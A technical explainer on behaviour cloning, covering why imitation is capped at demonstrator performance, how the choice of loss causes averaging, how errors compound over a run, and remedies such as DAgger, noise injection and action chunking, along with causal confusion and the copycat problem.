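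Reinforcement learning can discover route C, but only if the learner sometimes tries it. The average in the reinforcement learning formula covers the learner's own actions, so a route with zero probability never contributes to it. Reinforcement learning therefore needs exploration, which means trying actions not already known to be good. A cloned policy may take C by accident if the network fits the data imperfectly, but behaviour cloning doesn't record that the parcel arrived, so the policy doesn't become more likely to take C again.

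*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes the result as a performance "ceiling", because a learner without a reward or some other correcting signal has no way to improve on the demonstrator. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide to training language models, imitation can teach anything a person can demonstrate, but nothing that a person can judge without being able to demonstrate it.

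### How the loss changes what is copied

The argument so far depends on log loss and a model that can represent several alternatives at once. Many robot and driving policies instead output a single action, such as a steering angle, and minimise the squared difference from the demonstrator's. If the policy outputs $c$ and the demonstrator's action is $a$, the average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(a - c)^2\right] = \text{Var}(a) + \left(c - \mathbb{E}[a]\right)^2$$

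Only the last term depends on $c$, and it is zero when $c$ is the demonstrator's average action, which may be one the demonstrator never took.

Suppose a driver approaching a tree steers 20 degrees left half the time and 20 degrees right the other half. A copy trained to minimize mean squared error learns the average, zero degrees, and drives straight into the tree. Its error is $20^2 = 400$, while always passing safely on the left has an error of $(0 + 40^2)/2 = 800$. A copy trained this way can therefore do far worse than the demonstrator, even with unlimited data.

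Log loss avoids this if the model can put probability on left and right without putting any on the middle. One way is to divide the range of steering angles into bins and learn a probability for each. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, proved that log loss with binned actions makes the best possible use of the demonstrations in the worst case. The rounding error also stays manageable if the controlled system is stable and the policy is smooth enough. However, binning each control separately can produce combinations that no one demonstrated. If a person reaches either high and left or low and right, the copy might reach high and right. *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* (2023) shows a binned policy choosing points outside the demonstrated range for this kind of reason. Diffusion policies avoid this problem because they generate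 all the controls together.

Log loss does not by itself prevent averaging. If the model can represent only a single bell curve of actions, the most likely curve is centred on the demonstrator's average action, as Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues note in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026). Squared error, for its part, yields the average only at its exact minimum. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), a study of driving policies, points out that a real network trained on squared error may instead settle on one of the demonstrated actions.

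*Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models* (Baliesnyi, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2023) reports a mild version of the tree problem on a real car. When a network that predicted a single steering angle drove the car, it swerved slightly towards side roads where they joined the main road. The swerves were small because the human drivers had rarely taken such turns. Averaging may not be the full explanation, since the networks were trained to minimise absolute error, which is minimised by the median, not the mean.

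The single-angle network still drove best overall. On a narrow rally track, the safety driver intervened 1.7 times per 20-minute run, compared with 2.3 to 4.7 times for networks that could represent several angles. Each network had only three runs, so the differences are uncertain. But following a road seldom involves a real choice between left and right, and being able to represent several angles clearly wasn't decisive.

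Prediction accuracy is also misleading when several actions are good. In *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*, LeCun, Muller and colleagues trained a network to steer a 50-centimetre truck around obstacles. The network disagreed with the human driver about whether to go left, right or straight in 35.8% of test frames, yet their plot of the steering angles suggested that it would have hit few obstacles. In some of those frames either side was safe, and in others the network turned slightly earlier or later than the driver. To limit variation in timing, the researchers had the driver always turn at about the same distance from an obstacle.

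### Whether keeping alternatives explains the success of diffusion policies

Recent evidence mostly contradicts the common explanation that diffusion policies succeed because they can keep several alternatives, or modes. In *Much Ado About Noising* (2025), Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues tested policies on 28 common benchmarks, focusing on flow policies, close relatives of diffusion policies that also turn random numbers into actions. Earlier comparisons had often given the newer policies better networks, so Pan and colleagues also trained the same networks with squared error. The two kinds of policy did about equally well on most tasks. The flow policies had a clear advantage only on a few tasks that required high precision, such as hanging a tool on a frame.

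Three further tests suggest that alternatives don't explain even that advantage.

- The researchers drew many actions from a flow policy in situations where several choices seemed reasonable. The actions formed a single cluster.
- They replaced the policy's random choice with the average of 64 choices. If the policy had been choosing between left and right of a tree, this would have been disastrous, but success on the tool-hanging task fell only from 80% to 76%.
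- They made new demonstrations with a policy that always took the same action in the same situation. Flow still beat squared error on tool hanging, by 72% to 64%, although its lead had been larger on the human data (78% to 58%).

Pan and colleagues attribute the advantage to refining the action in several steps, with a training target for each step and some added noise. A stripped-down policy performed about as well as flow, even though it used only two steps and wasn't trained to learn the full range of actions.

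The modes may be missing because the demonstrations are sparse. Two people might go around an obstacle on different sides, but the camera images and joint positions would rarely be identical when they chose a side. A network can then learn to go left from one starting point and right from a slightly different one. In a simulated kitchen where people had done the chores in various orders, the squared-error policies varied the order about as much as the flow policies did.

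Datres and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by estimating how many distinct alternatives the data contained. Most of the simulated benchmarks averaged between 1.0 and 1.2 alternatives per situation. They then created a real choice by having a surgical robot grasp tissue in one of two ways. The estimate rose to about 2.3 for longer action chunks. The policy trained with squared error averaged the two grasps and failed every time. Policies trained this way also failed completely on four simulated navigation tasks with 2 to 16 valid paths.

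Even so, a policy doesn't have to keep every alternative to succeed. On the tissue task, one policy used only a single grasp and still succeeded 85% of the time. Keeping every alternative can also cause failures. On the two navigation tasks with 16 paths, policies that covered nearly all the paths succeeded only 37% to 52% of the time. Flow and diffusion policies turn nearby random numbers into similar actions, so some numbers that fell between those for two good paths produced a useless path in the middle.

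*Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) found that ordinary diffusion policies suppress some of the demonstrated alternatives, and developed a training method that restores them. On simulated tasks with two alternatives, success barely changed. On two real tasks where the robot could use either hand, the new method made it use both equally often, but success fell from 75% to 60% on one task and from 100% to 90% on the other. A policy that copies the demonstrator more faithfully also copies the demonstrator's less reliable options.

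The alternatives are more valuable if another process will choose among them. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) gives the example of a search procedure that draws many candidate actions from a policy and picks the best. If the policy always proposes the same action, the search has only one option. Datres and colleagues add that a robot arm may need a second way to reach an object if an obstacle blocks the first.

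Language models, too, often need to give only one good answer. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, point out that a mathematics question may have millions of correct answers that differ in method, wording or punctuation. They proved that maximum likelihood can fail if the demonstrator's way of choosing among correct answers is too complicated to learn. Their method tries to learn which answers are correct instead of how often the demonstrator gives each one, and the number of examples it needs doesn't depend on how many correct answers there are. The learner no longer has to copy the demonstrator's habits, but it is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the demonstrator.

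### What "cannot exceed" means

Mathematically, a policy that exactly minimises the log loss on unlimited data from one demonstrator, and samples its actions from the probabilities it has learned, has the same expected return as the demonstrator in the same conditions. *What Broke & Why* states more broadly that a model trained to imitate can "at best, become as good as the demonstrator", which is too strong as a claim about every trained model.

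Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a related result for several demonstrators. Expected reward is a weighted average over the possible answers, so a model that reproduces an equal mixture of demonstrators gets the average of their scores and can't beat the best of them. The proof assumes that every demonstrator answers the same questions.

The result concerns averages, so a perfect copy can still succeed where its demonstrator fails. If the courier and the copy each made one delivery independently, the copy would be on time and the courier late in about 21% of cases ($0.69 \times 0.31$), and the reverse would happen equally often.

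Changing the procedure can also let a copy surpass its demonstrator. The copy can outperform the courier if it always takes its most probable route, or if it trains only on deliveries that weren't late. A language model that first imitates people and then trains against an automatic checker does more than minimise the log loss, so the limit on pure imitation doesn't apply to it.

The result also doesn't apply exactly to a real network, which only approximates the demonstrator's policy. A small error in the proportions is as likely to help the courier's copy as to hurt it. But when a robot threads a nut, most deviations from a working movement will make it miss, and one miss can put the arm in a position that no demonstration covers.

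## How small errors grow during a run and how to contain them

A cloned policy trains on situations its demonstrator reached, but during a run it has to act in situations its own actions led to. Researchers call this difference distribution shift.

Compounding error is the gradual growth of small mistakes during a run. Suppose a cloned policy steers a car along a lane. At first the car is in the middle, as it was in the demonstrations, and the policy steers almost exactly as the driver did. A small error leaves the car a few centimetres to the right of the driver's path. The next camera image is slightly unfamiliar, so the next prediction is slightly worse and the car drifts further. After a few seconds it may be at the edge of the lane, where the driver never went, and no demonstration shows how to steer back. Careful drivers make the problem worse in one respect, because their recordings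 contain fewer recoveries.

### A 1% error rate over 100 steps

Suppose a policy has an independent 1% chance of choosing a wrong action at each step, and every step on course earns a reward of 1. If it can correct each mistake at once, it loses one step's reward per mistake, so it loses an average of $100 \times 0.01 = 1$ unit of reward over a 100-step episode.

Now suppose a mistake can't be undone, as when the car leaves the road. The policy then loses the step with the mistake and all the steps after it. The chance that it has gone wrong by step $t$ is $1 - 0.99^t$, so the average number of lost steps is

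$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1 - 0.99^t\right) \approx 37$$

| Steps in the episode | Chance of no mistake | Steps lost if mistakes are permanent | Steps lost if corrected at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 78% | 3.0 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 61% | 10.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 37% | 37.2 | 1 |
| 200 | 13% | 114.3 | 2 |
| 400 | 2% | 302.8 | 4 |

Doubling the length of an episode doubles the loss if mistakes are corrected immediately, but nearly quadruples it if mistakes are permanent and the episode is short. This faster growth slows in long episodes only because the policy can't lose more steps than the episode contains. Most tasks fall between these extremes. If getting back on course takes five steps, the policy loses about five steps in 100.

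### The quadratic bound

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell gave the classical bound in 2010. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average share of steps at which the learner would disagree with the demonstrator, measured in the demonstrator's own situations. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation and each step earns between 0 and 1, then

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \le \varepsilon H^2$$

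Suppose the learner and the demonstrator start from the same situation and get the same random outcomes. Their episodes are identical until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree somewhere in $H$ steps is at most $H\varepsilon$, and the learner can then lose no more than the episode's whole reward, which is at most $H$. The expected loss is therefore at most $\varepsilon H^2$. We assume nothing about what the learner does after the first disagreement, so the bound has to cover the worst case. For a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the bound is 100, which is the most reward an episode can give.

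Ross and Bagnell also described a task in which a learner with error rate $\varepsilon$ loses about $\varepsilon H^2$. But Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, point out that behaviour cloning would solve that task perfectly after a single demonstration. They proved that no method can always avoid the factor of $H^2$. For any learner, there is a task with $|S|$ possible situations in which $n$ demonstrations leave a loss of at least about $|S|H^2/n$.

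The demonstrator in their setting may follow a different rule at every time step, so the learner can't use what it sees at step 36 to predict what the demonstrator would do at step 37. At each step, the chance of meeting a situation missing from the data is about $|S|/n$. Over the whole episode this adds up to about $H|S|/n$, and after meeting one such situation the learner may fail for the rest of the episode. Letting the learner practise and question the demonstrator for $n$ episodes doesn't improve the worst case, because it still learns nothing about situations that never come up. Knowing exactly how the world responds to each action does help. For a deterministic demonstrator, Rajaraman and colleagues found a method that uses this knowledge to reduce the factor from $H^2$ to $H^{3/2}$.

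### When longer episodes cost less than the classical bound suggests

Most real learners use the same network at every step. Foster and colleagues showed that this makes a large difference. If the learner minimises log loss, its loss of reward is, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, at most

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $R$ is the largest total reward an episode can give, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can represent. For a real network, a measure of complexity replaces the count. If every step can earn 1, then $R = H$ and the bound grows in proportion to $H$. If the only reward is 1 for success at the end, then $R = 1$ and the bound doesn't depend on the length of the episode.

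The classical argument allows every mistake to spoil a different episode. Suppose the learner has $n$ demonstrations and an error rate of $1/n$, spread evenly over all steps. The demonstrations contain $nH$ steps, so the learner would disagree with them about $H$ times, and training would have corrected those mistakes. An error rate that high can survive only if the mistakes bunch together in rare episodes, roughly one in $n$. The learner may fail such an episode completely, but further mistakes in it add no more loss, so the average loss is about $H/n$ instead of $H^2/n$. This reasoning fails if the learner has a separate rule for every step, because each rule has only $n$ examples to correct it.

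The result has three main conditions: the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy, and longer episodes don't require a more complex policy. People rarely meet the first condition. Foster and colleagues proved that when the demonstrator's actions vary and every step carries a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow as $H^2$.

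Their experiments used trained networks as demonstrators and gave each learner the same network design with fresh weights. They varied episode length from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so that longer episodes weren't worth more. For a simulated walking figure, the gap between learner and demonstrator hardly depended on length. In the Atari game BeamRider, the gap shrank slightly as episodes got longer, perhaps because each demonstration then contained more examples. The gap did grow with length when a small language model had to close a series of brackets in the right order, a task that needs a more complex policy as the series gets longer.

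The condition that the learner can represent the demonstrator's behaviour may be the one that fails most often in practice. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) tested learners that could not see everything their demonstrators saw, and found that behaviour cloning's performance depended strongly on the horizon. This suggests that a mismatch between what the learner can represent and what the demonstrator does may cause errors to compound more than a shortage of data does. More demonstrations of the same kind would not remove this mismatch.

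### Why continuous actions can be much worse

Foster and colleagues count any difference between the learner's action and the demonstrator's as a mistake. This makes sense for words or game buttons, which a learner can match exactly. But if a driver steers 10.2 degrees and the learner steers 10.3, that also counts as a mistake. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which a learner with $n$ examples can come within about $1/n$ of the right action, yet its expected rate of mistakes, counted this way, is 100%. At that rate, the earlier bound allows the largest possible loss.

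With continuous actions, the harm from a small deviation depends on whether it shrinks or grows. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that it can grow exponentially even in stable systems, where the effect of a push fades quickly both when nobody is steering and when the demonstrator is. For some of these systems, any learner with a smooth, deterministic policy makes an error over a run of $H$ steps that is at least proportional to $1.05^H$ times the error achievable on the demonstrations, up to a cap. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

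The proof uses two systems that look the same in the demonstrations. The demonstrator never deviates sideways, so the learner has to guess how to react when it deviates itself. Call the strength of the learner's reaction $a$. With one choice of constants, each step multiplies a small sideways deviation by $1.2 + a$ in the first system and by $-0.95 + a$ in the second. The deviation shrinks only if the multiplier lies between $-1$ and $1$, so $a$ must be below $-0.2$ in the first system and above $-0.05$ in the second. No value of $a$ works in both, and the learner can't tell which system it is in. The best compromise, $a = -0.125$, makes the deviation grow by 7.5% a step in either system, or more than a thousandfold in 100 steps.

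Both systems settle down if left alone, so doing nothing would be safe, but it would not copy the demonstrator. In the system with the multiplier $1.2 + a$, copying the demonstrated response cancels an interaction that would otherwise damp the deviation. In a simulated system of this kind, random actions eventually caused smaller errors than every policy Simchowitz and colleagues trained.

Both sets of results can be true because they start from different assumptions. Foster and colleagues assume that the learner can match whole episodes exactly with high probability, while Simchowitz and colleagues consider actions for which it can't do this. Dividing the actions into bins makes exact matches possible again, but it adds a rounding error that can grow, so Cao and Xie needed stability for their guarantee. The exponential result is also about the worst case. The walking figure in Foster and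 colleagues' experiments had continuous controls, but the learners controlling it did no worse in longer episodes.

Simchowitz and colleagues also found that ordinary behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth in errors if the demonstrator's recordings vary enough to cover situations near the usual path. But if the system is unstable without someone steering it, like a broom balanced on a hand, they found that for some tasks no method that learns only from ordinary demonstrations can avoid this growth.

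### Recognising compounding error

Developers usually check a cloned policy by measuring its prediction error on demonstrations they kept out of training. This check can miss compounding error completely, because the held-out recordings contain only situations the demonstrator encountered. When Simchowitz and colleagues trained a policy on their simulated system, its held-out error fell throughout training while its runs got worse.

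The mismatch isn't always so severe. For the walking figure, Foster and colleagues found that held-out log loss predicted reward well. Held-out squared error was less reliable, and some checkpoints with about the same error earned very different rewards.

A robot's motor controller can also change how much a prediction error matters. Seo (2026, *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*) analysed robots whose controllers pull each joint towards a commanded position, like a spring and damper. In this analysis, a policy's risk of failure depends on its held-out error multiplied by how much the controller amplifies errors. The guarantee against failure is loosest for stiff, lightly damped controllers and tightest for soft, well-damped ones. A developer who compared controller settings by held-out error alone could therefore choose the worse setting.

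The timing of failures gives a better clue. In the example with permanent mistakes, about 10% of runs have gone wrong by step 10 and 63% by step 100, so more steps are lost late in the run. But late failures aren't conclusive, because the end of a task may be harder. It helps to mark the first visible slip in each run. If runs without a slip nearly always succeed and runs with one nearly always fail, the policy hasn't learned to recover. Another test is to start the policy from a situation late in a demonstration. If it can finish from there but fails when it has to reach that point by itself, the problem is probably the state in which it arrives.

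Cowling's frozen robot arm failed on the first frame, in a position that every demonstration contained, so showing it how to recover from mistakes would not have helped. A policy that relies on a misleading cue, a problem called causal confusion, can also have low held-out error but perform poorly when run.

### Making recovery examples from existing recordings

The remedies for compounding error either give the learner examples of recovery or limit how it responds to its own deviations. Pomerleau trained his driving network, ALVINN, with an early version of the first approach. His program shifted and rotated each camera image to show the road as it would look from a van that was off to one side or pointing the wrong way, and paired each altered image with a steering angle that would bring the van back.

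This takes no extra driving, but the program has to calculate what the camera would have seen and the right correction. That is fairly easy for a van on a flat road, but much harder for a ball slipping out of a gripper, where the correction depends on friction and on exactly how the fingers touch the ball. ALVINN's successful drives don't show how much the altered images contributed, since the network was also trained on ordinary driving data.

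### Asking the demonstrator about the learner's mistakes

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects the missing examples from the demonstrator. Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published it in 2011. It works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator what they would have done in each of those situations.
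4. Add the answers to the earlier data, train again on everything, and repeat from step 2.

If the policy drifts towards the edge of the lane, the next round of training includes images from there, paired with the driver's steering to correct the drift. The training data gradually come to resemble the situations the policy encounters.

How much this helps depends on whether the demonstrator could repair the learner's mistakes. Let $Q^\star(o, a)$ be the expected reward from situation $o$ onwards if the learner takes action $a$ and the demonstrator then takes over. The recoverability constant is the most that one wrong action can cost:

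$$\mu = \max_{o,\,a}\left[Q^\star(o, \pi^\star(o)) - Q^\star(o, a)\right]$$

If the learner makes mistakes at a rate $\varepsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself, it loses at most $\mu \varepsilon H$ over $H$ steps, where $\mu$ is the most steps the demonstrator would lose in recovering from one mistake. With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the bound is 1 step if the demonstrator could recover immediately ($\mu = 1$) and 5 if recovery would take five steps ($\mu = 5$). If a mistake sends the car over a cliff, $\mu$ can be as large as $H$. The bound is then $\varepsilon H^2$ again, and asking the driver for the correct action after the mistake doesn't help because the car can't recover.

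Foster and colleagues proved that when the same policy is used at every step and the learner can represent the demonstrator, no method of questioning the demonstrator improves on their bound in every case. Questioning can still help when repairing a mistake is easier to learn than avoiding it, a benefit unrelated to episode length. They constructed a two-step task in which the demonstrator's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but the second action that makes up for a wrong first one is simple. Behaviour cloning needs more demonstrations as the pattern gets more complicated, while DAgger can learn the repair from a few episodes without learning the pattern.

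In *To Distill or Decide?*, DAgger depended less on the horizon than behaviour cloning did. But the demonstrators were computer policies, which can easily label thousands of situations. A person has to say what they would do without controlling the machine or feeling how it responds. The unfinished policy also has to act, which may be dangerous. In a common variant, HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), a person watches and takes over when something goes wrong. These interventions can be combined with a reward, which gives the learner information that corrections alone lack.

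Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested a partly automated version of HG-DAgger in a simulator, where a robot had to pick up a table leg and screw it into a table top. They marked where each failed run went wrong, reset the simulator to that point and had a scripted expert finish the task. After three rounds of 40 corrections, the policy had mostly stopped missing the hole and failing to screw in the leg. But when the scripted expert hesitated as people do, the robot still sometimes lined up the leg repeatedly without inserting it. The corrections contained the same hesitation, so they may have reinforced this behavior.

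### Adding noise while recording

Demonstrators can also record recoveries before there is a policy to correct. While the demonstrator controls the machine, a computer adds a small random push to each command. The demonstrator has to keep getting back on course, and the recordings show how to do it.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) that this can keep errors from growing exponentially, even in systems that are unstable when nobody is steering. They showed that the learner's error during a run is at most proportional to its error on the recordings times the length of the episode. The proof requires that the system and the policies be smooth and that the demonstrator be able to steady the system after a push.

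Random pushes are a reasonably efficient way to find the deviations that matter, because they enter the system through its commands, just as a learner's mistakes do. If the system magnifies deviations in some direction, it magnifies the pushes in that direction too, so the recordings contain the most information about the directions in which errors grow fastest. Where the pushes have little effect, the learner's errors also grow slowly.

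The recording has to contain the demonstrator's command without the added push. When Zhang and colleagues trained a simulated running robot on commands that included large pushes, the results were catastrophic, while training on the clean commands improved performance. Some demonstrations should have no noise, because the pushes move the machine off the path it will normally follow. With enough noisy demonstrations, however, the exact proportion of noise-free ones made little difference.

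On the same running robot, adding simple noise worked about as well as DAgger and as DART, an earlier method that adjusts the noise to the learner's errors over several rounds. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger and DART sometimes did worse than simple noise. DAgger trained partly on situations that only a poor early policy would reach, and DART sometimes shaped its noise too aggressively. Simple noise also needs only one round of recording and doesn't require running an unfinished policy. But the demonstrators in these experiments were trained networks, which, unlike people, don't tire or lose their grip when noise disturbs the controls. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method may be unsuitable for very dexterous work. For example, a push at the wrong moment could ruin a demonstration of threading a nut.

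### Action chunks

Action chunks reduce compounding error without new data. A policy that reads the camera image at every step responds to its own deviation each time, and a wrong response can make the deviation larger. A policy that carries out ten actions before reading the next image can't enlarge the deviation this way during the chunk. If the system is stable by itself, the deviation fades in the meantime.

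Zhang and colleagues proved that if the system is stable and the action chunks are long enough, the error during a run is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, no matter how long the episode lasts. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system. The proof also assumes that the learned policy would be stable in the learner's own implicit model of the world.

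Many robot arms satisfy the condition on the system because their motor controllers pull them towards a commanded position. On the simulated tool-hanging task, Zhang and colleagues found that carrying out several actions at a time greatly increased success, while predicting several but carrying out only the first helped much less. Carrying out several actions at a time was disastrous for the simulated running robot, which isn't stable without constant corrections.

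Measurements of trained policies cast some doubt on how often the stability condition holds in practice. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) introduced small action errors in individual situations and tracked them, both while the policy finished its chunk and when it took a new observation. The error clearly faded in few situations, and where the measurement was precise enough to tell, it often grew. The study recommends training on disturbances if a policy has to recover from errors, because ordinary imitation doesn't reliably teach recovery.

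Researchers often say that chunks help by shortening the episode, since a policy that acts in chunks of ten makes only a tenth as many decisions. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested this with delayed policies, which base each decision on camera images from several steps earlier. A delayed policy still makes a new decision at every step, so it doesn't shorten the episode. The table gives success rates on simulated tasks with human demonstrations, using the best setting for each kind of policy.

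| Tasks | Latest observation, one action | Action chunk | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 household tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Fitting a square nut on a peg | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Hanging a tool | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

On the household tasks, a fixed delay did better than chunks, so making fewer decisions can't be the main benefit there. Lazzati and colleagues attribute this to earlier observations containing less accumulated error and looking more like the demonstrations. They proved that in smooth, predictable systems, a chunk of $k$ steps and a delay of $k$ steps have the same upper bound on how much errors compound, which grows as $(k+1)^{H/k}$. For $k = 10$, the bound grows by about 27% a step. Without a delay or a chunk, the error can double at every step in the worst case.

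On a tool-hanging task, a policy with a fixed delay performed worse than one that predicts actions in chunks. A chunked policy learns to predict the same action from many earlier observations, and combining these predictions may cancel some of their errors. Lazzati and colleagues closed most of the performance gap by taking a chunked policy and choosing a delay at random for each step.

Apart from limiting compounding error, chunks help policies copy people, who pause, hesitate and follow plans that a policy with only one or two frames of memory can't infer. Zeng and colleagues compared human demonstrations with those of scripted experts whose actions depended only on what the policy could see. Policies trained on human demonstrations did best when they carried out several actions before looking again, while those trained on scripted ones generally did best when they looked at every step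 or nearly every step. The only exception was a policy trained on just 100 scripted demonstrations, which did best with four actions at a time, an advantage that disappeared with 200 or more demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues conclude that compounding error matters most when data are scarce, and that chunks usually help mainly by making up for a short memory.

This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' tool-hanging result, in which chunks helped even though the demonstrator was a network that saw the full situation and had no memory. Zeng and colleagues suspect the learner had too little data. They also note that the demonstrator failed about 30% of the time, so discarding its failures may have changed the behaviour the learner had to copy.

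Executing actions in chunks makes a robot slower to react. If it is shaking one pill out of a bottle, it has to stop as soon as the pill appears. When Zeng and colleagues tried this with a real robot, increasing the policy's memory from two frames to eight reduced the best number of actions between looks from eight to two and raised the success rate. In the simulated table task, with 1,000 scripted demonstrations that included human-like pauses, policies with 12 to 20 frames of memory and at most three actions between looks succeeded up to 93.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the best policy with two frames.

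But a longer memory needs more data. With 200 of the same demonstrations, the policies with long memories still did poorly when they looked again that often. Lazzati and colleagues had only 50 demonstrations for each household task, and found that policies with long histories usually performed very badly. With a long history, a policy has many more combinations of observations to learn from and can pick up more misleading patterns.

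## When the learner relies on the wrong cue

Causal confusion means predicting the demonstrator's action from something that accompanies it but does not cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two identical networks learn from the same recordings of a person driving. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the recorded braking accurately, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on. When the first network drives, the light comes on only after it brakes, so it does not brake for a pedestrian who steps into the road.

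### Why more information can make driving worse

Suppose, in this thought experiment, that each stop lasts 50 frames and the light lags the pedal by one frame. A network that brakes whenever the light is on is then wrong on two frames per stop, when the driver starts to brake and when the driver lets go. A network that watches for pedestrians will probably make more mistakes, because it has to judge who is about to step into the road, so training favours relying on the light. But the light doesn't help on the frame where the driver starts to brake, and the rest of the stop depends on that frame.

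Switching the light on by hand would expose the mistake, because the driver would take no notice:

$$P(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on}) \approx 1, \qquad P(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on})) = P(\text{brake})$$

The term $do(\text{light on})$ means that someone sets the light, whatever the driver is doing. Recordings of ordinary driving show only the first relationship.

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They gave some policies the demonstrator's previous action as an extra input, which in the games appeared as a small number on the screen. Policies without this input approached the demonstrator's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while the others needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, adding the number reduced the error on held-out demonstrations but also lowered the score in the game.

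They also cite an experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues that compared two driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, one with a record of the car's recent positions and one without. The policy with the record had lower error on held-out data (0.834 against 0.989), but it drove only about half as far and collided about twice as often. The collision counts varied widely.

### Finding the cause by intervention

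As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose first training one network on observations with randomly chosen inputs blanked out, along with a list of which ones are missing. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ possible selections, and the same network can act on any of them. They then run the network with different selections and record the total reward of each episode. If episodes earn more reward when the previous action is blanked out, that input is probably misleading. A linear regression estimates the effect of each input separately, so they don't have to try every selection.

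On both control tasks, this method identified the right inputs within tens of episodes. In another version, the demonstrator says what to do in the situations where the different selections of inputs disagree most. This version needed far fewer answers from the demonstrator than DAgger, but it didn't work on the Atari games.

The method has only passed tests with cues that the researchers planted. It also needs inputs that each describe one thing, so for the games the researchers first had to train another network to compress the screen into 30 to 50 separate factors. Unlike behaviour cloning, it requires either practice runs with a reward or a demonstrator who is still available.

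### The copycat problem

A learner's own last action can mislead it in the same way as the brake light. A policy that sees two successive camera frames can often infer that action from them. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) found in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* that such policies tend to repeat it, which they called the copycat problem.

Suppose the demonstrator's action changes on 50 of every 1,000 steps. The rule "repeat the last action" is then right 95% of the time. A policy that responds to the traffic and is right 94% of the time scores lower, even though it gets about 47 of the 50 changes right and the repeating rule gets none. If the repeating rule starts with the car braking at a red light, it will keep braking after the light turns green.

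Predicting probabilities doesn't solve this. If a policy uses only the previous action as a cue, it minimizes log loss by assigning a 95% probability to repeating that action. Sampling from those probabilities makes it change its action about once every 20 steps, as often as the demonstrator does, but at moments unrelated to the traffic light. A network can combine both cues, but once it has learned to repeat the previous action, only one step in 20 provides much training signal for using the light.

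Wen and colleagues expected the problem to arise whenever the demonstrator's actions change slowly and the learner can recover past actions from what it sees. To detect it, they trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine actions alone. On six simulated robot tasks, the prediction error was 3 to nearly 40 times smaller for the cloned policies than for their demonstrators. More predictable policies tended to earn less reward, and some copies of a running robot never took a step.

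The history was still useful, because a single frame didn't show how fast the robot was moving. Policies with two frames did better on five of the six tasks. Wen and colleagues therefore kept the history, but trained a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, and trained the policy to make that difficult. The second network also received the current action, so training didn't push the policy to discard information that the two actions shared. On a hopping robot, this raised the held-out prediction error about tenfold but more than doubled the reward. Adding a general limit on how much information the features could carry raised the reward further, to 1,086, compared with 293 for ordinary cloning and 1,780 for the demonstrator.

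The method did not yet help much with camera images. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) introduced an alternative for such images. One part of the network receives the history and learns to predict how the action will change, and knowing the last action helps little with this task. The other part combines the resulting features with the current image to choose the action.

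### The stopped car that stays stopped

A car can get stuck in this way even if its policy has no memory of earlier frames. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained policies in a simulator to act on one camera image and the car's current speed. In the demonstrations, a stationary car nearly always stays stationary on the next frame, so a speed of zero predicts not accelerating. The policies stopped too often and had trouble setting off again, which Codevilla and colleagues named the inertia problem.

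The researchers couldn't remove speed from the network's inputs, because a driver needs it to judge when to brake. Instead, they trained the network to also estimate speed from the image, which encourages it to detect visible reasons for going fast or slowly, such as a clear road or a traffic light.

The camera image from a car at a traffic light includes a cue to start moving, but the learner gives that cue too little weight. This differs from the case of Cowling's frozen robot arm, which had no visible cue to start moving.

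### Robots that need a memory

Some tasks are impossible without a history of earlier steps. A robot that has to put two handfuls of marshmallows in a bowl and then press a button must keep track of how many handfuls it has added.

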